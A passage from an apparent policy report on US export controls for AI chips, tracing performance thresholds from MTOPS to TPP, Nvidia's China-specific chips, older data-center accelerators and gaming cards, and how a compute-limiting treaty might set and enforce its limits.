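Officials based the limits on what companies were about to sell. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was slightly above the 26,000 of a computer that makers expected to release a few months later. In May 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* had criticised the government for relying on manufacturers' stated plans for mass production instead of actual sales. CCRE, a coalition of computer companies, welcomed the August limit but called it a short-term fix that advances in technology would soon make obsolete.

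By law, the President also had to tell Congress about every military use that a higher limit would allow. GAO found that his August report covered 22 such uses, while a study by government contractors had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those 172 uses, 47 needed between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the government was opening to civilian buyers.

MTOPS was also becoming less accurate. Government and industry experts told GAO that the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. Officials, company representatives and academics who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Supporters of MTOPS replied that it at least gave everyone a common standard, and that nobody had found a better one.

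In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses, adopted a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). By June 2006 the United States was using it too, as GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) confirms. APP is calculated as follows:

APP = (W × R) for each processor, added together

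R is the processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, and the United States set its Tier 3 limit at 0.75.

An H100 performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Even with the lower weight, its APP is 10.2, more than thirteen times the 2006 limit. But APP ignores 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so a processor that worked only on short numbers would score zero, however good it was at training AI. APP suited the physics simulations that officials feared in 2005, but by 2022 they needed another measure for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses APP for complete computers, and in 2023 it revised a licence exception based on APP. TPP could become outdated in the same way if developers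 find a training method that relies on something other than multiplication and addition.

The United States had also begun to base some controls on how chips would be used. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that in January 2003 it lifted most controls on general-purpose microprocessors but still required a licence for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. This spared the makers of phones and personal computers, but exporters had to find out how their customers would use the chips.

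### The first version of 3A090

The controls on AI chips began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) explained that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design weapons and monitor its own citizens. A chip fell under the new entry if it met both of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- links to other chips with a total speed of at least 600 GB/s

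The limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator on sale since 2020. Its TPP is 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. The H100, which was just reaching customers, far exceeded both limits.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by bringing a chip below one threshold. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s. The H800 came in 2023, with the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but links of only 400 GB/s. The table compares these chips with later ones.

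| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | When China needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | From 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | From October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3,350 | From 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 3,350 | From October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | From April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 4,800 | Always, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |

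Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers from 34 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion. This made it much less useful for scientific simulation but hardly affected AI work. The H800's APP would be about a thirtieth of the H100's, while their TPP is the same.

Slower links make it harder to train one model on many chips, but developers can partly compensate with better software. DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved some of each chip's processing units for managing communication and designed the model to reduce how much data the chips had to exchange. The model performed close to the best in the world. The link limit probably made this work slower and more expensive, but it didn't prevent it.

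For about a year, Chinese companies could buy as many A800s and H800s as Nvidia would sell them. BIS then restricted these chips too, but it could not recall those already sold. A treaty that covered existing hardware could correct such a mistake more fully, because inspectors could add the chips to their register later. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, which would be easier if the treaty had also required sellers to keep records of chips below the limit.

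### The density test and the H20

In October 2023 BIS removed the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to put a data-center chip under 3A090. This covered the A800 and H800. BIS also added the density test and the lower TPP bands. The agency, which had received 43 sets of comments, extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to many other countries through which the chips might travel (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

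Some companies asked BIS for more time to adapt. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. In the 1990s, by contrast, the law slowed the government down when it tried to relax a limit. A delay in relaxing a limit burdens companies for a few more months, but a delay in tightening one lets buyers acquire hardware that may last for years. A treaty could therefore let officials tighten a limit immediately but require a longer review to loosen it.

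In response to the 2023 rule, Nvidia released the H20, which fell just under the new limits, and similarly slowed versions of gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090 D. Because BIS no longer tested how fast a chip could exchange data with others, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed as well as faster memory.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use.

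The government did this by letter, without changing the published text of 3A090. This let it act quickly, but other companies and governments couldn't read the exact limits. One limit was probably 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, which it offered in 2025, has a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, and a bill in Congress that year used 1,400 GB/s as a limit.

An agency can set a limit for a single American company in a private letter. A treaty could not, because each member would need to know the limits to check that the others were following them. But publishing a limit also lets manufacturers design chips just below it. Nvidia released such chips in 2022 and 2023, and it did much the same once it knew the private limit.

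The government soon changed its mind. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The H20 itself had not changed since April, so its technical properties cannot explain the reversal. In December President Trump said that he would also allow sales of the much faster H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

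### Case-by-case review

The following month, BIS put the H200 decision into a rule that opened case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names two such chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs arithmetic at the same speed as the MI300X, so it has the same TPP of 20,918, which is 0.4% below the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s.

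The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and a fifth more memory bandwidth, so BIS was now willing to consider a more capable chip than the one the government had blocked nine months earlier. The H200 still needs a licence, because BIS changed how it judges applications but not which chips 3A090 covers.

As BIS explains in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must also meet several conditions that have little to do with a chip's speed:

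- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- Sales to China do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory tests the chips, although it may test a sample from each batch.
- The buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

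The requirement for prior sale in the United States prevents a manufacturer from designing a new chip just below 21,000 and exporting it under this policy. The limit on sales to China has a similar effect because it is measured against American sales, and a chip made only for the Chinese market would have none. A treaty could take the same approach by listing the existing products that are exempt and treating every new design as covered until inspectors had examined it. This would slow the release of ordinary consumer chips, so the treaty would need a quick review for clearly harmless products.

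Other parts of the policy serve American commercial interests. BIS said it was acting to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and it protected the supply of chips to American customers. BIS will also consider a Chinese company's application for the H200 if the company's data center is in China, but it still presumes that it will refuse the same company if the data center is in Malaysia. The chip's performance can't explain this difference, though there may be other good reasons for it, such as the risk of smuggling.

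### The same numbers in Congress

Members of Congress have used BIS's figures in their own proposals. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its annual defense bill. It would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. It declared that the government should refuse export licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with any of the following:

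- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- link speed of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a combined total of 1,700 GB/s or more

Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December. The act would have written the 4,800 figure from 2022 into American law, and BIS could not have changed the figure without Congress.

The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. It refers to 3A090 and the related entry for computers instead of setting its own performance figures, so its coverage would change whenever BIS revised those entries. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress a chance to block particular chip exports, as it can with arms sales.

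A treaty would have to make the same choice. Fixed numbers in the main text would protect the limits from lobbying and changes of government, but would become outdated. Numbers in an annex that a technical body could revise would be easier to update, but easier to weaken.

### What would move a treaty's threshold?

The technical pressures on American limits would also affect a treaty. Ordinary processors become faster, buyers combine them, and manufacturers improve whatever a rule does not measure. MIRI estimates that most home PCs have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, or a TPP of 1,584 to 5,280. Those at the bottom of this range would reach 4,800 after 1.6 doublings. This would take two years if speeds rose as fast as the Tier 3 limit did between 1996 and 2002, or about five years if they doubled every three years.

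Officials in the 1990s raised the limit as computers got faster. That was reasonable for many of the uses that worried them, since a given weapons calculation needs roughly the same amount of arithmetic from one year to the next. AI training, however, needs less arithmetic as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, then about three and a half to four and a half years from now, one home PC could do the work that takes sixteen H100s today, even if home PCs did not improve. A treaty's limits would therefore have to fall while ordinary computers got faster, and eventually no limit would be both enforceable and safe unless governments slowed one of these trends. The MIRI draft already restricts research on algorithms. The same reasoning would support restricting the performance of new consumer chips, which would be much less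 popular.

Export limits rose in the 1990s largely because American companies wanted to sell abroad and feared losing customers to foreign rivals. A ban joined by every major chip-producing country would weaken that fear, because foreign companies would have to follow the same rules. But manufacturers would still lobby to keep their newest products uncovered, and governments would want to exempt their own military computers. Governments might also suspect each other of seeking higher limits to help domestic chip makers.

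GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government had again justified a higher limit mainly by pointing to the availability of faster computers. Officials were explaining why each limit had become inconvenient without establishing what harm the next one would allow. A treaty could guard against this by stating the calculation behind its threshold, such as how many chips it would take to complete a forbidden training run in a year. Later officials could then repeat the calculation with new chips and algorithms, and other governments could check whether a proposed change was safe.

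## Which older data-center chips fall below the line?

In American trade policy, a "legacy chip" usually means one made with an old manufacturing process, such as the controllers in cars and washing machines. People also use the phrase for AI accelerators that newer models have replaced, but most of these are not legacy chips in the trade-policy sense. Nvidia's V100 went on sale in 2017, but TSMC made it with a 12-nanometre process that only a handful of companies can match even now. The MIRI draft sets the boundary for advanced chips at 28 nanometres, so the V100 counts as advanced.

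Google began using its first TPU in 2015. The chip has flat transistors, performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and can run trained models but not train them. Its TPP is 736, far too low for 3A090.

### How the thresholds sort them

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to any exported chip, whatever its age. The table shows where seven older accelerators fall, with the newer L4 for comparison. Where a chip came in several versions, the figures are for the standard one.

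| Chip and year | TPP | H100-equivalents | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 339 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 16 | 732 | Neither |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 16 or 32 | 900 | Neither |
| Nvidia T4 (2018) | 1,040 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 16 | 320 | Neither |
| Google TPU v3 (2018) | 1,968 | 0.12 | About 3 or more | 32 | 900 | .b or neither |
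| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 0.32 | 6.0 | 40 or 80 | Up to 2,039 | .a |
| AMD MI100 (2020) | 2,954 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 32 | 1,229 | .b |
| Nvidia A10 (2021) | 2,000 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 24 | 600 | Neither |
| Nvidia L4 (2023) | 1,936 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 24 | 300 | .a |

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is 4% above the limit of 4,800. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, giving it a density of 6.04, which is also above the limit of 5.92. The A100 would therefore stay in paragraph .a even if BIS raised the TPP limit to 5,000. Nvidia also sold the A30, which uses the same die with about half the arithmetic units switched off. Its TPP of 2,640 puts it in paragraph .b.

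These classifications affect the second-hand trade. The A100 is slow enough to qualify for the case-by-case review of sales to China that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2026. But Pillsbury points out that the policy covers only exports from the United States, so an A100 retired by a data center in Singapore would have to be shipped to the United States first to qualify. The rules are more lenient for data-center chips in paragraph .b, such as the MI100, which are eligible for an exception that can replace a licence with advance notice to BIS.

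The V100 falls outside both paragraphs. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,000. Because this is below 2,400, BIS would control the chip only if its density were at least 3.2. Its die measures 815 square millimetres, so its density is 2.5. A standard server of that period held eight V100s, with a combined TPP of 16,000, slightly more than an H100's. An exporter needs a licence under 3A090 to ship an H100 to China, but not to ship that server.

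The L4 has a lower TPP than the V100, but its density of 6.6 puts it in BIS's strictest category. TSMC made the L4 with a much newer process, which fits nearly the V100's arithmetic speed onto 294 square millimetres. An L4 draws 72 watts and a V100 draws 300, so a buyer could put far more L4s in a building. But the V100 does arithmetic slightly faster and reads its memory three times as fast, so it generates text faster for a single user if the model fits on both chips.

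The density limit can be arbitrary for chips that nobody designed with it in mind, as two others in the table show. The A10 falls below it by less than 1%. Google has said only that the TPU v3's die is smaller than about 650 square millimetres. The TPU v3 falls under paragraph .b if its die is 615 square millimetres or less and under neither paragraph if it is larger, so an inspector would have to ask Google or measure a chip.

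### How many are still running

Nvidia does not publish how many accelerators it sells, but the research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 2.64 million data-center GPUs in 2022 and 3.76 million in 2023. The H100 reached customers only late in 2022, so nearly all of the 2022 chips were older models. Including earlier years, Nvidia has probably sold several million accelerators older than the H100. Many of these are slow chips like the T4, and nobody outside the companies involved knows how many still work.

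Companies seem to keep older data-center chips for a long time. Microsoft stopped renting out its P100 servers in 2023. It rented out its main V100 servers until September 2025, more than seven years after it introduced them. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said in November 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. The same month Michael Intrator, chief executive of the cloud company CoreWeave, said that customers had booked all of its A100s. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years in its accounts, so it has an interest in showing that they last.

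The best evidence on failures comes from large computers. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and found that a chip's survival depended heavily on how well it was cooled. Titan's GPUs were older than any in the table. For newer chips, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that faulty GPUs or GPU memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost each year, and nearly half would still work after eight years. Many of these faults are temporary, so the real loss is probably lower, although it may increase as chips age.

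Most owners therefore retire accelerators because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space. A large company often moves them to less demanding jobs first, and may later sell them to a firm that refurbishes and resells them or pay a recycler to shred them for their metals. V100s reach the public through resellers, which in 2025 offered them online for a few hundred dollars each, along with adapter boards that let the server version work in an ordinary PC. Governments also sell old machines. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired supercomputer for climate research, for about $480,000. Cheyenne had no accelerators, but a similar auction could put thousands of them on the market.

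### What they can still do

Developers trained many well-known models on chips that are now old:

| Model | Chips | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The original transformer, large version (2017) | 8 P100s | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) | V100s, number unpublished | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepMind's Gopher (2021) | 4,096 TPU v3s | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Meta's LLaMA, 65-billion-parameter version (2023) | 2,048 A100s | About 5.5 × 10^23 |
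| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | Reportedly about 25,000 A100s | About 2 × 10^25, an outside estimate |

Of these runs, only GPT-4's would have exceeded the MIRI draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP, but all except the first would have needed approval. Summit, another Oak Ridge supercomputer, had 27,648 V100s until the laboratory shut it down in November 2024. At half their rated speed, those V100s would have reached the 10^24 limit in about a week.

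Old chips do have handicaps that TPP does not measure. The V100, for example, cannot train faster by using 8-bit numbers, as the H100 can. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s at half speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. The draft leaves groups of up to 126 V100s unmonitored, and a group of 126, with almost the same total TPP as the H100s, would need about 15 days. Nvidia also dropped the P100 and V100 from version 13 of CUDA in August 2025. Owners can keep using version 12, but the newest software increasingly won't run on it.

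For running existing models, memory matters more. A V100 with 32 GB can hold a 13-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, and a T4 can hold a 7-billion-parameter one. Models of these sizes are useful for chatbots and research, but they are far smaller than the ones that worry the MIRI team.

### When a broken chip counts as a working one

A government could evade a treaty that counts chips by declaring ten thousand accelerators broken, taking them off its register and then repairing them in secret. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would treat broken, defective, surplus and otherwise decommissioned AI chips as working until their destruction is officially certified. The treaty's technical body would approve the method of destruction and oversee the work. Owners could not destroy chips on their own, or salvage or resell parts without permission.

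One argument for the rule is that broken accelerators can often be repaired. A fault in the power supply or the circuit board can disable a card whose processor is intact. Oak Ridge had the GPUs in its Titan supercomputer reworked three times, once to fix their circuit boards. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia AI chips that the United States had banned from export to China, and that one of them repaired up to 500 a month.

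Under the draft, a dead chip counts toward the threshold until an official certifies its destruction. Someone with sixteen H100s needs no monitoring, but if one fails and the owner buys a replacement, the collection counts as seventeen chips and becomes a covered chip cluster. A recycler could reach the threshold without owning any working chips. The draft's definition of a cluster includes chips that are merely in the same place, so 127 dead V100s on a warehouse shelf would put the warehouse on the register. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, which, read literally, includes chips sold as scrap.

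The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, objected that the national quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule made no allowance for replacing failed items one for one. It also gave a hypothetical example in which chips with a total TPP of 0.9 million used up 2.7 million of quota because they were counted again in each country they passed through during manufacture. A treaty would avoid double counting if it recorded where each chip is instead of adding up shipments. It could also count a failed chip and its replacement as one during a grace period, provided that the owner hands over the failed chip by a deadline.

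Certified destruction has precedents. Scher and colleagues point to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which listed by name the warships that its members had to scrap, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Inspectors could not watch several million accelerators being destroyed one by one, as they can with ships, so they would need regional centers that destroy chips in bulk. Matching each chip to its entry in the register would be harder than shredding it, because inspectors can't read a dead chip's serial number electronically, and someone could move the printed label to another card.

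### Are old chips worth covering?

Power consumption is a stronger reason to ignore some old chips than others. It takes 47 P100s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and they draw about 14,000 watts where the H100 draws 700. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs roughly $11,700 a year, which would add up to the price of an H100 within three years. Matching an H100 with V100s takes only eight, which draw 2,400 watts and add about $1,500 a year in electricity. At a few hundred dollars each, they would also cost much less to buy than an H100, though servers, cooling and technicians would add to the bill. T4s and A100s are more efficient still. V100s, T4s and A100s would all be useful to a secret project that could not buy new accelerators.

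The Semiconductor Industry Association also objected that the AI Diffusion Rule covered "more mature, less advanced chips" already in use in fields such as education and agriculture. The complaint is fair when a rule applies to single chips or small groups, though the association's members sell chips and wanted a looser rule. A threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents would avoid most of this problem. A school would need 244 T4s to exceed it, and a farm business with a few servers would be far below it. Most of the burden would fall on universities and small cloud companies that still run large numbers of V100s.

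The argument for covering old chips is that there are many of them and they are hard to trace. BIS's limit on remote access doesn't count uncontrolled chips, so a foreign data center could rent any number of V100s to Chinese companies. If V100s had counted, those in the Summit supercomputer alone would have come to more than four times the limit. Sellers in other countries have kept no shared record of who bought such chips.

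The MIRI draft covers these chips when they are in large groups, but governments could lose track of them when they are sold. It asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If that threshold applies to the total computing power of each sale, a buyer could collect V100s seven at a time without attracting attention. If it applies to each chip, no sale of any accelerator in the table would count, however large. Scher and colleagues did not require registration of every chip, partly because they expect few loose ones to remain once inspectors have catalogued the clusters. That is more plausible for H100s, which are recent and expensive, than for V100s that have passed through several owners. They also hope that engineers could fit existing chips with remote security controls within one or two years, but only if governments were already tracking the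 chips.

Governments could buy the old chips instead. At $300 each, a million V100s would cost $300 million, less than the price of 10,000 H100s in 2025. Prices would rise once sellers knew a government was buying, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of the rest of the treaty.

A treaty would still need to define which old chips it covers. A performance threshold low enough to cover the V100 and T4 would also cover many gaming cards. The treaty could avoid this by listing the chips by model in an annex. Nvidia, Google and AMD have released a limited number of data-center accelerators since 2015, so officials could name them all. The list would rarely need revision because it would contain only past products.

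## Are gaming graphics cards covered?

American export controls cover only the fastest gaming cards, although many others exceed the lower thresholds in 3A090. A note that BIS added in October 2023 excludes a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers.

Without the note, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would control ordinary mid-range cards. Nvidia's RTX 5070, which went on sale in 2025 at $549, has a TPP of 1,976 and a die of 263 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.5. That would put it in paragraph .a, alongside the H100. BIS said it wanted to keep the new, lower limits from covering a growing number of chips made for other purposes. It also asked the public how to exempt more chips that would not help train large AI systems.

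Nvidia uses the same die design, the AD104, in the L4 accelerator for servers and the RTX 4070 for gaming PCs. The two have similar TPPs, 1,936 for the L4 and 1,865 for the RTX 4070. Under the note, BIS controls only the L4, because Nvidia markets it for data centers and the RTX 4070 for games.

### Cards above the limit

A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph .a, but exporters can get permission more easily than for an H100. In 2023 BIS created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for what it described as consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities.

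To send such a card to China, an exporter needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to consider the risk to national security. If nobody objects, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship the whole order. Otherwise the exporter has to apply for a licence. Sales to military users do not qualify. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked BIS to set up a formal review procedure and to let exporters appeal if BIS turned them down.

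In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved transactions that need no notice into a second license exception, Advanced Computing Authorized. These include transfers within China, so a buyer who lawfully imported a fast gaming card can resell it to a civilian there without notifying BIS. If a treaty required individual cards to be registered, regulators could also lose track of them when they are resold.

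The hardware journalist Jarred Walton listed the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, among the products that needed a licence from 17 November 2023, and wrote that exporters should expect refusal. The rules formally allowed Nvidia to keep selling the card in China by giving notice, but it designed a slower card for that market instead, which suggests that it did not expect the notice procedure to succeed.

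BIS also controls computers that contain these cards. One commenter asked it to exclude civilian computers with a single controlled chip. BIS refused, because sellers could then get around the controls by installing chips in computers before shipping them.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nvidia's fastest gaming cards fall under the same export-control entry as its accelerators, so distributors must now check whether they need a licence to send them to those countries.

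Chip makers have two main objections to controls on mass-market products. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in 2024 that such controls help foreign rivals. The market for cutting-edge chips alone may be too small to justify a rival's investment, but controls on slower products give it many more potential customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) also objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's effect on gaming, which it said had "no nexus to national security". A treaty that also binds China would remove most of the first objection but not the second, which concerns whether these products are dangerous at all.

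### The cards Nvidia designed for China

The RTX 4090, which Nvidia released in 2022, performs 330.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 330.3 × 16, or 5,285, which is a third of an H100's and 10% above the limit. An inspector could easily double this figure by mistake. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* describes TPP as double a card's highest throughput multiplied by the bit length, but Nvidia's throughput figure already includes the doubling, so this method would give 10,570.

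Nvidia switched off 11% of the processing units in the RTX 4090 D, which reduced its TPP to 4,707, 2% below the limit of 4,800. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*, the D was roughly 10% slower than the original in AI work and only 5% slower in games. Owners could match the original by overclocking the D, or running it above its rated clock speed, by about 12%. An increase of 2% is enough to reach the limit, but BIS uses the manufacturer's rating, so overclocking doesn't change the card's classification.

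The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, is well above the limit. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, a figure that assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Halving it to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by 4, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 6,704. The Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, is advertised at 2,375 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,750. Nvidia kept all the graphics units this time and slowed only the AI arithmetic, so the card runs games about as fast as the original.

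In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the 5090 D with a version that has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s instead of 1,792 GB/s. The new bandwidth is just below the 1,400 GB/s that the US government probably set as a limit in its letter to Nvidia about the H20. If so, the government had begun to restrict gaming cards based on memory bandwidth, which the published exclusion does not mention.

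Nvidia announced no new gaming card in January 2026 at CES, the trade show where it had unveiled the RTX 5090. Its second-fastest cards are also slowly approaching the limit. The RTX 4080 of 2022 has a TPP of 3,119, and the RTX 5080 of 2025 has 3,602. At that rate, Nvidia's second-fastest card would reach the 4,800 limit around 2029. BIS wrote the exclusion to keep gaming cards out of 3A090 as technology advanced, but its ceiling is fixed, so the exclusion will cover fewer of them over time.

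### How many cards equal sixteen H100s?

If gaming cards count as AI chips under the MIRI draft, anyone who keeps enough of them together has a covered chip cluster. The table shows how many it would take to exceed sixteen H100-equivalents, a combined TPP of 253,440.

| Card and year | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Cards needed | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
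| RTX 4060 (2023) | 967 | 0.06 | 8 | 272 | 263 | No |
| RTX 5070 (2025) | 1,976 | 0.12 | 12 | 672 | 129 | No |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | 3,602 | 0.23 | 16 | 960 | 71 | No |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | 4,707 | 0.30 | 24 | 1,008 | 54 | No |
| RTX 5090 D (2025) | 4,750 | 0.30 | 32 | 1,792 | 54 | No |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 | 1,008 | 48 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 | 1,792 | 38 | Yes |

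Forty-eight RTX 4090s have a combined TPP of 253,680, which exceeds the limit by less than a twentieth of one card's TPP. At their launch price of $1,599 each, they would cost about $77,000, compared with roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s. Shops have often charged more than the launch price, and the buyer would also need computers to put the cards in, but the gaming cards would still cost much less. MIRI describes sixteen H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, but a much poorer lab could afford the same arithmetic speed in gaming cards.

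Slower cards cost almost the same for a given amount of computing power. At launch prices, the 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000, while the 71 RTX 5080s and the 129 RTX 5070s each cost about $71,000 in total. A ban that covered only the top cards would not make evasion much more expensive, because someone could buy mid-range cards instead and pay for more computers and electricity. The 129 RTX 5070s draw up to 32 kilowatts, compared with about 22 for the 38 RTX 5090s and 11 for sixteen H100s.

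### What buyers do with gaming cards

Researchers were training AI models on gaming cards long before Nvidia released the H100. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current wave of AI research, on two GeForce GTX 580s in under a week.

Companies now sell and rent gaming cards for AI. The American firm tiny corp has offered a computer with six RTX 4090s, or two H100-equivalents, for $25,000. Customers can rent RTX 4090s by the hour on marketplaces such as Vast.ai. In November 2023, the press reported that Chinese workshops had taken apart thousands of RTX 4090s and moved the processors and memory to new circuit boards with slimmer coolers, so that several cards would fit in one server. Workshops later sold versions with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount.

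BIS's exclusion depends on how the maker designs and markets a chip, regardless of how the buyer uses it. A company could fill a server room with RTX 4090 Ds for AI training, and they would still be gaming cards under 3A090. The test also gives manufacturers a reason to label powerful chips as gaming products. The distinction is even harder to draw for professional cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia sells for both desktop workstations and servers. It uses the same processor design as the RTX 5090 but has 96 GB of memory.

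BIS has a partial remedy, because some of its rules depend on how a product will be used. An exporter who knows that a customer in China will use a product in a supercomputer generally needs a licence, even if BIS otherwise leaves the product uncontrolled. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. An RTX 4090 D performs about 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so a system would need roughly 2,700 of them to reach the 32-bit threshold. The MIRI draft would require monitoring for as few as 54 of these cards.

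The supercomputer rule also depends on what the exporter knows. One commenter told BIS that a customer could quietly expand a small installation until it became a supercomputer, and asked for a list of the sites that concerned the government. BIS promised to keep adding such sites to its list of restricted organisations, but said it did not expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China. Shops that sell gaming cards know even less about their customers. A treaty could rely less on sellers by requiring whoever gathers the cards in one place to report them, and by having inspectors look for unreported sites.

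### How gaming cards differ from data-center chips

Gaming cards have less memory than accelerators, but they are also slower, so their ratio of memory to speed is similar. Forty-eight RTX 4090s have 1,152 GB of memory and a combined memory bandwidth of 48,384 GB/s, both about 10% less than sixteen H100s. But each RTX 4090 has less than a third of an H100's memory, so a developer has to split a large model into more pieces.

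Gaming cards exchange data with each other much more slowly than data-center chips do. Nvidia removed NVLink, its fast connection between chips, from gaming cards after the RTX 3090. RTX 4090s communicate through a PC's expansion slots at up to 64 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s for an H100. A 70-billion-parameter model produces 140 GB of adjustments in each training step, which a 4090 would need at least 2.2 seconds to share, instead of 0.16 seconds for an H100. The delay hardly matters if a step takes a minute to compute, but if it takes a second, the cards spend most of their time waiting for data. The delay would be longer between cards in different computers, unless the owner bought fast network equipment.

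Nvidia also restricts gaming cards by contract. Since late 2017 the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, has prohibited installation in data centers, except for blockchain processing. This protects Nvidia's sales of more expensive accelerators. The licence does little to stop a government or company that Nvidia can't enforce it against, and the Chinese workshops show that people are willing to ignore it. Inspectors could still use it as evidence, since a company running hundreds of GeForce cards in a data center would have to explain why Nvidia's terms did not apply.

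### The dispute over a ban

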